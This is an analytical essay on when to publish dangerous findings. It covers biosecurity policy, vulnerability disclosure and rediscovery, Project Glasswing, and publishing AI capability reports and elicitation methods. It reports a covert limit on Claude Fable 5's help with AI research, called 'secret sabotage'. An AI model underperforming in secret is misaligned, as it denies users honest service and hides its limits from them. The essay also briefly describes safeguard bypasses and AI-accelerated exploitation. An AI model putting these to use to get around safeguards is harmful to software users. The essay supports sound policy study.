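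The policy uses federal funding to reach some research that the government does not fund. A university that takes any federal life-science money must also check its privately funded projects and report the dangerous ones each year, though the policy does not forbid that work. The policy only "strongly" encourages institutions with no federal money to adopt similar procedures, but refusing may count against them if they later apply for grants or contracts. NIH's draft biosafety policy would likewise apply only to institutions that NIH supports.

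Restricting only federal funding leaves a small gap in biology, because the government pays for so much of the research. In AI the gap would cover nearly the whole field, because private companies do most frontier research and fund it with money from investors and customers. A ban on federal funding for, say, training models to break into computers would bind university groups and some government laboratories, but not the companies with the most capable models. The ban could even make matters worse, since university researchers are among the few outsiders able to check what the companies say about their models. As a customer, the government could put safety conditions in its contracts with AI companies, but a company that dislikes them can turn down the contract.

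The 2026 policy also exempts purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign country or organisation of concern takes part. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. The 2014 pause also left out computer modelling, which was reasonable when models mostly helped experts who would do the experiment themselves. The exemption is harder to defend when an AI model might give the design to a much less skilled person. The White House plans to form a group of officials to monitor this kind of work, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. Until Congress or the agencies go further, the ban does not cover a company that trains a model to design pathogens, both because its money is private and because its work is computational.

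Nextgov also reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for synthetic DNA orders. Such a law would cover both private and public buyers, and would apply at the point where a digital design becomes a physical organism. It would not address AI capabilities that don't require a laboratory, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

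## When does publishing a finding help attackers more than defenders?

Knowing the mutations described in the H5N1 papers could have helped both health agencies and attackers. Anyone deciding whether to publish such findings has to estimate what each group would gain and how much of that the group would have learned anyway.

### What a publication gives away

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, even without the details. Proof that something is possible can also encourage others to attempt it.

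An attention hazard can come from facts that are already public. Adversaries have to search through many ways to do harm to find an effective one, and publicity about a particular danger shortens the search. For example, constant discussion of how to defend against viruses may suggest to them that viruses make better weapons than explosives or chemicals.

A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy, such as the way an organisation runs its work. A research paper is a poor source of this kind of knowledge, as Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in the H5N1 dispute.

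The NSABB's first plan for the bird flu papers was to publish the idea and withhold the data. Withholding data protects against people who cannot fill in the details themselves, and AI is making that group smaller, at least for software. Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about AI, relays a report from Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. About ten minutes after the maintainers shared a repair for discussion, a website was receiving probes for the flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy, who also found that AI agents could find the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about".

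The probes followed a public repair, which reveals much more than a rumour, and Madhavapeddy knows this software far better than most attackers do. But if an agent needs only a rough description, a vague public warning about a software flaw may help attackers nearly as much as the details would.

### What attackers gain

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe set out the main factors in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They consider only how publication affects deliberate misuse and leave aside its other benefits, such as economic growth.

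Publishing a finding gives attackers little if they would have discovered it themselves or got it from other attackers. Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude that argument because if everyone relied on it, everyone would publish. Instead, they want researchers to consider which decision they would like the whole field to make. This is sound advice for a field that can agree on a norm, but it is less useful to a researcher whose rivals are certain to publish next week, because holding back would protect hardly anyone.

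Attackers must also notice and understand a paper before they can use it, and they may still need money, equipment and skills that it does not supply. Some defensive research is useful to attackers too. The design of a system for detecting attacks can show how to avoid detection, and Bengio and colleagues point out that tools for finding software flaws may help criminals find and exploit those flaws.

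The attackers who gain most from a publication are those who can use the finding but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and its size depends on what is published. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have had is new to almost everyone, including very capable attackers. A working attack program extends the zone to people with hardly any expertise.

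A single AI paper can have several such zones. Its ideas mostly help skilled groups, its code helps less skilled ones, and its trained model helps people who could not afford to train it. AI tools also move the zone's boundaries for other research. They help less skilled people apply a paper, which brings in new attackers, but they also help people discover the results themselves, which makes the paper less important.

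### What defenders gain

Defenders, too, may already know what researchers have found. A warning is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one matters. If a technology has only one obvious misuse, the people responsible for stopping it have probably thought of it.

Publication can also recruit more people to work on a defence, but only if they have time to do it. Willison quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, who received about 20 security reports through the project's hosting site in its first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month. About three-quarters of the reports contained something that needed attention. A project in that position needs help with the warnings it already has more than it needs new ones.

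The next factor is whether an effective fix exists. Some weaknesses can be removed with a small change, but others are part of how the whole system works. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld details of nearly all the software flaws its Mythos Preview model found, because more than 99 percent of them had no fix yet. A fix also has to reach the people at risk. A company can fix its own website for every visitor at once, but other fixes require millions of people to act separately.

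Secrecy can hurt defenders more than the attackers it is aimed at. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding an AI model delays only those who have no other way to get a similar one. A state agency may be able to steal the model or use a foreign equivalent, but a small hospital probably can't.

Commey describes a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack using commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. This is only one incident, and the obstacle was a model's safeguard rather than a withheld research finding, but it shows that people who design a restriction with attackers in mind should also check how it affects defenders.

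### Software, pathogens and AI models

For ordinary software flaws, most of these factors favour publication once the vendor has had time to prepare a fix. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Attackers may well find the flaw without help anyway, because software flaws are easier to find than most scientific discoveries are to make.

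Some security weaknesses are hard to fix even after they are published. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many hotels and offices use. There was no simple remedy short of replacing the systems building by building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Both sides were following the habits of their trades, but the locksmiths had the better argument, because the usual case for disclosure assumes that people can distribute a fix cheaply. A flaw in a cryptographic standard presents some of the same difficulty, because everyone who uses the standard has to move to a new one.

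Pathogens are harder still to defend against, because nothing like an automatic software update can protect people from a virus, and some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine after decades of work. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that biology currently favours attackers. Publishing can still be the better choice if it leads to a treatment within a reasonable time. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, since publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help defenders build better shelters.

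In 2020, AI researchers were borrowing arguments about publication from computer security. OpenAI had released its GPT-2 text generator in stages, and two students who rebuilt it to show that the delay was futile compared OpenAI's delay with the month or so that is common before software flaws are disclosed. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison was misleading, because AI misuse often exploits people's ordinary habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. No software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice, and that trust is useful to them.

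Software that detects AI output is only a partial defense against misuse. The makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, used a detector to filter its output. The articles that got through were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. Checking telephone calls for artificial voices would also mean monitoring everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

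Their argument holds for fraud and disinformation, but AI models now also find software flaws and may help people with biology. Whether publishing helps attackers more than defenders therefore depends on what a model helps someone to attack. When defenders learn that a model can hack, they can repair the software it would target. They have far fewer ways to respond to a method that makes a model better at designing pathogens, so the case for publishing that method is much weaker.

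### A simple comparison

These factors reduce to a rough rule. Publishing lowers the expected harm when:

(chance of attack if published) × (share not stopped if published) < (chance of attack if withheld) × (share not stopped if withheld)

The "share not stopped" is the fraction of an attack's potential harm that gets past the defences. Publishing a finding usually raises the chance of an attack, because more people know how to carry one out, and lowers the share not stopped, because defenders know what to prepare for.

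Suppose that publishing a finding creates a 20 percent chance of an attack, and that prepared defenders would let 30 percent of the harm through. The expected harm is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 of what an attack would do if nobody defended against it. Withholding the finding lowers the chance of an attack to 5 percent, but unprepared defenders would let 80 percent of the harm through. Withholding is still better in this case, because the expected harm is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04.

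Now suppose other people are likely to rediscover the finding, which raises the chance of an attack under secrecy to 10 percent. The second product becomes 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08, and publishing is better. The two options are equal when the chance under secrecy is 7.5 percent, so a fairly small mistake about how likely rediscovery is can reverse the decision. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody could defend estimates this precise for most real findings.

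The rule is more helpful when one factor dominates. If no defence is possible, 80 percent of the harm gets through whether or not the finding is published, and publishing gives 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16, four times the figure for withholding. Publishing then reduces harm only if it makes an attack less likely, which is rare. So whether a fix exists matters more than almost anything else.

The rule also treats all attackers as alike. Commey separates them, again for the release of AI models. If each group has a constant chance per year of finding a substitute for a withheld model, then the ability that release adds for that group by a given date is:

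usefulness of the model × e^(−yearly rate × years)

The exponential term is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, about 39 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of defenders would still have no substitute, so release helps defenders more if the model is equally useful to both. But it helps opportunistic attackers most, because they have almost no other way to get such a model. In Commey's simulations, full release, restricted access and two intermediate policies were each best under some assumptions. The key quantities are still unmeasured.

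The rule leaves out the scientific benefits of publication, which may be large enough to justify some extra risk of misuse. It also leaves out trust, which WHO's network for sharing virus samples depends on. Users who learn that a company hid a danger from them may not believe its later reassurances.

This comparison also leaves out irreversibility. Researchers can publish a withheld finding later, but they cannot take back a published one. When the two sides of the comparison are close, this is a reason to wait, though not a decisive one, because people whom an early warning would have saved cannot recover their losses either. Waiting also depends on everyone who holds the finding keeping it secret, and any one of them may decide to publish.

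Finally, estimates from either insiders or researchers deserve some suspicion. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to secrets is the main source of power for many insiders, so they tend to see publication as a danger. Researchers have the opposite bias because they need publications.

### How soon does someone else find it?

In the example, changing the chance of rediscovery changed the answer. The best evidence about that chance comes from software. According to *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), the Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed for three years in OpenSSL, a program that protects much of the web's traffic. Then a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm each found it within a few days of each other.

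*Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) found that at least two parties independently discovered 15 to 20 percent of the flaws in a large dataset within a year. For Android, the figure was 13.9 percent within 60 days, 20 percent within 90 days and a little above 21 percent within 120 days. Most of the rediscoveries therefore came early, perhaps partly because vendors had repaired many of the flaws by then.

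The research organisation RAND reached a lower figure the same year. It studied 207 attack programs that a private group had developed between 2002 and 2016, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. RAND estimated that another party had about a 5.7 percent chance each year of finding a given flaw, and that flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average.

The two studies looked at different collections of flaws, so both figures could be right, but they support different policies. If rediscovery is as rare as RAND found, a government that keeps a flaw secret for its spies to use exposes its own citizens to little extra risk. If the higher rates are correct, flaws that the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of the previously unknown flaws that defenders detect in attacks each year.

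AI has probably made both figures out of date. In April 2026, Lang, an engineer at the software company Red Hat, told a security mailing list that several independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws while they were still under embargo, when only the people preparing a fix are supposed to know about them (Lang, 2026). In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, a researcher named Anand asks how many others have found a flaw and kept quiet if ten honest people have reported it.

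*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily AI models find known flaws again. It used 95 flaws that an AI system from AISLE, the researchers' company, had discovered, and gave ten cheap models the code without describing the flaws. A separate model checked whether each report correctly identified a known flaw's cause and effect. The best model found 65 of the 95 in four attempts, and all ten together found 85. But the test told the models which files to examine, which made the search much easier.

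*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reports much weaker results on six flaws connected with Mythos Preview. Each of three models made 18 attempts, three for each flaw. GPT-5.5 found the target five times, Claude Opus 4.7 once and Kimi K2 never. Some flaws are evidently still hard to find again, including many in code written in C, an older language. Most of the flaws that every model missed in the AISLE test were in C code. Neither experiment used the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so both probably understate what a well-funded attacker could now do.

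There are no comparable statistics on rediscovery in biology. It should be slower, since someone who suspects which mutations matter still has to grow and test the virus. But two teams produced airborne H5N1 at about the same time, so even the results of difficult laboratory work can be rediscovered.

### Does secrecy ever work?

Computer security researchers often dismiss withholding as "security through obscurity". They argue that determined attackers will find the flaw anyway, so secrecy only keeps the public from protecting itself. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) partly supports this argument. It identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them, including 11 that nobody had previously known were attacked that early. A typical attack lasted 312 days.

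Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, thinks AI has strengthened the argument for publishing. Valsorda used to lead security for the programming language Go, and expected outside researchers to report flaws confidentially so that the team could ship a fix first. Valsorda thinks confidentiality matters much less now that attackers can run the same models as everyone else, and that the hard part is working out which of the many reported flaws are real.

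Secrecy can still work, however. Valsorda's argument applies to flaws that a widely available model can find, and some secrets last for years, according to RAND's figures. The most capable attackers are also only part of the danger. Thousands of criminals may be unable to uncover a secret that a foreign intelligence agency could find in a week.

Withholding a finding more often gives defenders time than permanent safety, and the delay helps only if they use it. In the earlier example, publishing at once gave an expected harm of 0.06. Suppose instead that the owners wait a few months, with a 1 percent chance of an attack in the meantime, and that by the time they publish, a repair lets only 10 percent of the harm through. The expected harm is then 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.028, which is lower than with either immediate publication or lasting secrecy. If defenders do nothing during the delay,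 it is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.068, which is higher than with immediate publication.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) lists three conditions under which delaying publication of a flaw protects software users. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, vendors must patch it before someone else finds it, and users must install the patch before attackers can use it to find the flaw. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold. With a model's help, Anand turned a published patch for the web framework React into a working attack in 30 minutes.

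Publishing a fix can reveal a security flaw earlier than intended. jefftk (2026), in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, describes how a Linux developer posted a fix publicly but told only a closed group of engineers how serious the flaw was. Someone else noticed the change, understood it and told the public, which ended the embargo.

Attacks are also coming sooner. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports data from the security firm VulnCheck for the first half of 2026. For half of the flaws that attackers exploited, the first confirmed attack came within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 days a year earlier. But attackers had exploited only 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people found with AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for other flaws. CyberScoop notes that the strongest flaw-hunting models were not running for the whole six months and that the count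 includes only detected attacks. So far, the evidence favors shortening publication delays over abandoning them.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before the company publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027, because it is seeing others find the same flaws more often. Less serious flaws get 45 days. If a repair needs longer, as with critical infrastructure or a change to a technical standard, the company will agree a separate schedule with the vendor.

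Landolt and colleagues propose giving defenders a new AI model before the public gets it. Defenders need this head start because they must test a repair and wait for people to install it, while an attacker needs only a working attack. Their mathematical model favours early access for defenders over both immediate release and no release, but it relies on abilities estimated by a panel of language models, so its numbers are weak evidence. In one practical example, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public could use the model.

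Such a head start probably won't last long. Commey cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. If a new closed model can find a flaw easily, its developer should expect anyone with enough computing power to be able to find the flaw within about half a year.

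A fixed publication deadline suits ordinary software because it puts pressure on vendors that would otherwise put off the repair. It makes less sense when the defenders are already working as fast as they can. In the botulinum case of 2013, a deadline set in advance could have made the toxin's genetic sequence public before an antitoxin was ready. But waiting for a defence is also risky, because it may never arrive and someone else may make the same discovery in the meantime.

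## Should AI developers publish what their models can do and how they were built?

A developer that has just finished a frontier model has to decide what to publish about the model, as well as about any flaws it finds in other people's software. A capability report describes what the model can do. "Training methods" here means how the developer built the model, including its size and architecture (the way its parts fit together).

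Capability reports and training methods are useful to different people. Customers, regulators and people preparing defenses against misuse can learn from a capability report, as can rivals who want to know what is achievable. Training methods are useful mainly to companies and governments, because few others, and almost no criminals, can afford to train a large model. The exception is a cheap technique for retraining an existing open-weight model, which many more people could use.

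### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam and abuse in bulk. It immediately released a small version, with 124 million parameters compared with 1.5 billion in the full one, and released larger versions in May and August. Meanwhile, it watched for misuse and let a few universities study the model. It released the full version in November.

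By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though that doesn't show whether the delay helped. Researchers at Cornell had found that readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's, 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10. Another group had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Critics had called the delay a publicity stunt and complained that outsiders couldn't check the danger. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thinks the worry was reasonable, because OpenAI didn't know what it had built.

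OpenAI also weakened the delay by publishing a paper that described the model's architecture and how the company had collected the training text. The two students who had rebuilt the full model by August worked from that paper and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it immediately sold access to the model and published many test results, including a score in roughly the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. But its technical report left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected that to change.

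Holding back GPT-2 kept a tool from people who might misuse it. Keeping GPT-4's methods secret while selling the model did very little to stop misuse, since any subscriber could attempt it, but it did keep the methods from companies rich enough to use them. That could still make the world safer if those companies would have been careless, but it would have made just as much business sense if they would all have been careful.

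### What companies leave out now

Most leading companies now follow the GPT-4 pattern. Anthropic published a long model card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but according to *Behold Mythos!* it did not disclose their parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods. DeepSeek is an exception. In January 2025 it published the size and architecture of its R1 model and much of the training method, though it had less to protect because it was also giving the model away.

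Capability reports have gaps too. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card. OpenAI had published the model card for its Deep Research tool weeks late, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail. The companies had voluntarily promised governments such reports. It is hard to think of a safety reason for these gaps, since the models were already in public use and an attacker could try them.

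Google DeepMind, which built its reputation on published research, has also become stricter about publishing scientific papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that scientists found it harder to publish work that revealed valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

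A company has an ordinary interest in keeping a valuable technique from competitors, and nobody is much worse off for not reading about it. But users need to know about weaknesses in its products. Delaying publication of a weakness is justified while someone prepares a fix, but the reported aim of the new rules was to stop competitors from benefiting.

DeepMind may have lost some staff because of the rules. Nolan cites the research firm Zeki Data, which found that the lab's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Zeki's founder noted that the lab was tightening its publication rules over the same period. But the largest group of staff who left recently went to Anthropic, which also keeps its training methods secret, so pay and company shares probably mattered more.

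### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had worked out how to exploit many of them. In the model card, Anthropic said it was not releasing the model generally because of this large increase in capabilities.

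Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected defenders. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use it to look for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could do the same. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage.

The few flaws Anthropic described in detail already had a fix. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. For many others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the description by the date it gave.

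On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that a general release would need very robust safeguards, which it had not yet developed and, as far as it knew, no one else had either. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fable's safeguards flag requests about cybersecurity and a few other subjects, and either refuse them or pass them to a weaker model.

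The company has since said that it and outside groups spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards in the weeks before the launch. So it probably had reason to trust them by June 2, but a defender who read that day's post would have expected a longer wait.

On June 12, after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials seemed to believe someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen the technique find only minor, known flaws. By October it was again offering Mythos-class models to vetted security professionals.

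### What attackers and defenders learned

Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. People had made the same complaint about GPT-2, but this time outsiders did test the model. The UK AI Security Institute found that it outperformed earlier models, especially on simulated attacks with many stages (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

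The research group Epoch AI then combined public results from about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index for *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The index mostly measures how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

Epoch AI could not establish a similar jump in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws on record at 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for extensive searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. The model was more clearly better at avoiding false alarms and identifying which flaws mattered.

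Attackers learned little from the news that AI can find flaws, since they could already have tried this with models on sale. The news that AI can exploit flaws was more valuable, but they could do little with it without a comparable model. Rival developers learned that the ability was within reach, though at least one of them seems to have been close already, judging by GPT-5.5.

Defenders with access to the model gained the most. In the first weeks they found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Everyone else got a warning and some advice, such as installing updates faster, which Anthropic admitted was not new.

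Outsiders can follow the repairs only in open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible flaws, reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, and learned of 629 repairs, about one for every eight reports. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 repairs in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings, and compared that number with all 37,966 possible flaws.

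Garrity's comparison is unfair, because maintainers cannot repair flaws that nobody has told them about. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the ledger also misses repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly to their own products. But one in eight is still a poor rate. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had already noted in September that the company's two tallies of repairs disagreed, which makes the programme harder to judge.

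Garrity also found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings. Headline numbers based on the model's own ratings therefore probably exaggerate the danger.

The main bottleneck is people. Anthropic hired six security firms to check findings, but it has sent maintainers more than 3,000 that the firms had not checked, some at the maintainers' request. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 findings. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. In the spring, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

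Organisations that repair their own code did much better. Anthropic's business customers used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by late May. Holding the model back gave large companies a useful head start but helped volunteers much less. There is no sign that the announcement led to a wave of attacks using these flaws. Of the 442 flaws publicly credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had exploited. That is reassuring, but Anthropic was still keeping most of the flaws secret.

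### Warning society or speeding up rivals

The case against capability reports is that they speed up the whole field. Impressive results attract investors and show other developers which lines of research are worth pursuing. If AI is dangerous, this leaves people less time to prepare.

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, which had begun testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. He wanted the centre to share more of what it learned, including the tests, the results, descriptions of what models did well and badly, and even small improvements in the design of AI agents where those were hard to separate from the results.

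Christiano mainly argued that people take precautions against abilities they know about. A company decides how well to guard a model by asking what a thief could do with it, so one that underestimates its model will guard it badly. Governments also respond mostly to what AI can visibly do. He thought that a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

He thought the harm from speeding up AI progress was much smaller than the benefits of publishing. The people pushing hardest for progress already work with the models every day and learn least from a report. Progress also depends on chips, money and trained researchers, which a report does not supply. His wild guess, as he called it, was that the benefits were five to ten times the harm.

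Part of the argument is arithmetic. Suppose that publishing brings forward AI progress by one day now. Some of that day comes back later, because developers have used up easy improvements that they would otherwise have made then. A day of preparation is also worth more once AI is very powerful and people can study the real dangers. Leaving aside any benefit from the information itself, the trade pays off if:

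(share of the day that comes back) × (value of a later day compared with a day now) > 1

Christiano guessed that half of the lost time comes back later and that a later day is worth at least two of today's. At two, speeding up breaks even (0.5 × 2 = 1), so the harm might be close to nothing even without the benefits of better understanding. But he was open to values between 0 and 0.9 for the share that comes back. If it is 0.2, a later day has to be worth more than five of today's for speeding up to be a net gain.

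Some critics replied that a warning is useless without a plan for acting on it. They expected developers to notice dangerous abilities and carry on anyway, and would have preferred to work on hard limits for the most powerful systems. Another worry was that companies would compete for the highest score on a danger test. One reader suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. There was also a long disagreement about whether better AI agents would make AI safer. One critic who rejected Christiano's view on this still thought that sharing what models can do was good on balance.

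Mythos Preview gives both sides some support. Companies and governments responded quickly to the warning. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put over five times as many patches as usual into one release. But repairing software and controlling access addressed the immediate danger without slowing the work that had created it, which is roughly what the pessimists predicted. Anthropic released a slightly stronger model two months later.

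Openness may make a race more or less dangerous, depending on the kind of race. In one mathematical model, developers can take risks with safety to get ahead. If luck still plays a large part in who wins, the race is more dangerous when developers hide their capabilities from one another. Revealing capabilities is more dangerous only if extra investment makes victory nearly certain. A company that thinks investment matters this much has a real argument for secrecy, but it also has a financial reason to think so.

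These arguments give little reason to publish training methods. The public would learn little from them about what to prepare for, and they help competitors far more than a test score does. Christiano's argument applies to training methods only where a capability is hard to explain without some detail of how the developer achieved it.

### Telling safety secrets from trade secrets

In 2023 Anthropic said that it rarely published research on improving AI capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. The same year, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing openly. A company that cared only about profit would withhold the same papers, so a company's stated reason is weak evidence of its motives, and its behaviour is better evidence.

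One test of whether a company is withholding information for safety or commercial reasons is to ask who could use it to cause the harm the company says it is preventing. Anyone with some skill can use an unrepaired software flaw, while a parameter count is useful mainly to another developer. It also matters when the secrecy is due to end, because a safety delay should last until a repair or some other protection is in place, whereas a commercial one lasts as long as the advantage does.

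| What the company withheld | Who could use it | When it came or comes out |
|---|---|---|
| The full GPT-2 model | anyone wanting fake text in bulk | after nine months |
| GPT-4's training methods | developers of large models | still secret |
| Some DeepMind papers | mainly competitors | after six months |
| Flaws found by Mythos Preview | anyone able to attack software | after a repair or a deadline |
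| Mythos 5's training methods | developers of large models | still secret |

Another sign is whether the company also hides bad news about itself. DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish product weaknesses counts against the company, unless attackers could use those weaknesses. A company with a real safety reason for withholding material should also be willing to show it to a qualified independent reviewer. OpenAI said in its GPT-4 report that it planned to give further details to outside advisers for this purpose. Outside evaluators now see some of this material at several companies, although the companies can redact parts of the evaluators' reports.

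The company should at least say when it is withholding something. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it secretly limited how much the model would help with AI research. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company reversed the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Such a limit might slow a careless developer, but it would also slow a competitor. Because the limit was secret, the researchers it affected could not object to it or tell whether the model was simply bad at the task.

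Finally, a company's losses from secrecy can help show how seriously it takes the danger. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales by holding back Mythos-class models, which suggests that it took the danger seriously. But the restriction also brought a lot of publicity, and partners were to pay for the model once their free usage ran out. A company loses almost nothing by keeping its training methods secret, apart perhaps from a few researchers who want to publish.

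These tests work well for a list of software flaws and less well for training methods. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning. If that is right, there is no separate hacking method to withhold, and the same training methods make the model both dangerous and commercially valuable. Anthropic would then have good safety and commercial reasons to keep those methods secret, and outsiders could not tell from the secrecy alone which mattered more.

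## Should elicitation methods and dangerous-capability test results be public?

People who test a frontier model for dangerous abilities learn what the model can do and which methods bring those abilities out. An attacker could use the results to choose a model and the methods to get more out of it. But outsiders need to know something about both to judge a company's claim that its model is safe.

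### Why testers need each other's methods

Testers can establish that a model has an ability by watching the model use it. A model's failure on a test is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, since the tester may have prompted it badly, given it too little time or left out a tool it needed. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 people, acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. One model gave bomb-making instructions to users who wrote the request in an unusual form, and researchers discovered this only after the model's release.

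Outside evaluators are especially likely to miss a model's abilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that they can usually only send prompts and read the answers, with little technical information and days instead of weeks to work. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who could retrain a model or examine its internal activity would have a better chance of finding a hidden ability.

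An evaluator who has to invent elicitation methods in four days will probably find less than the developer's own staff did. Sharing methods is an easy way to reduce that disadvantage. It also makes results comparable. If two companies report different scores on the same hacking test without disclosing their methods, readers can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or from how well each team tested them.

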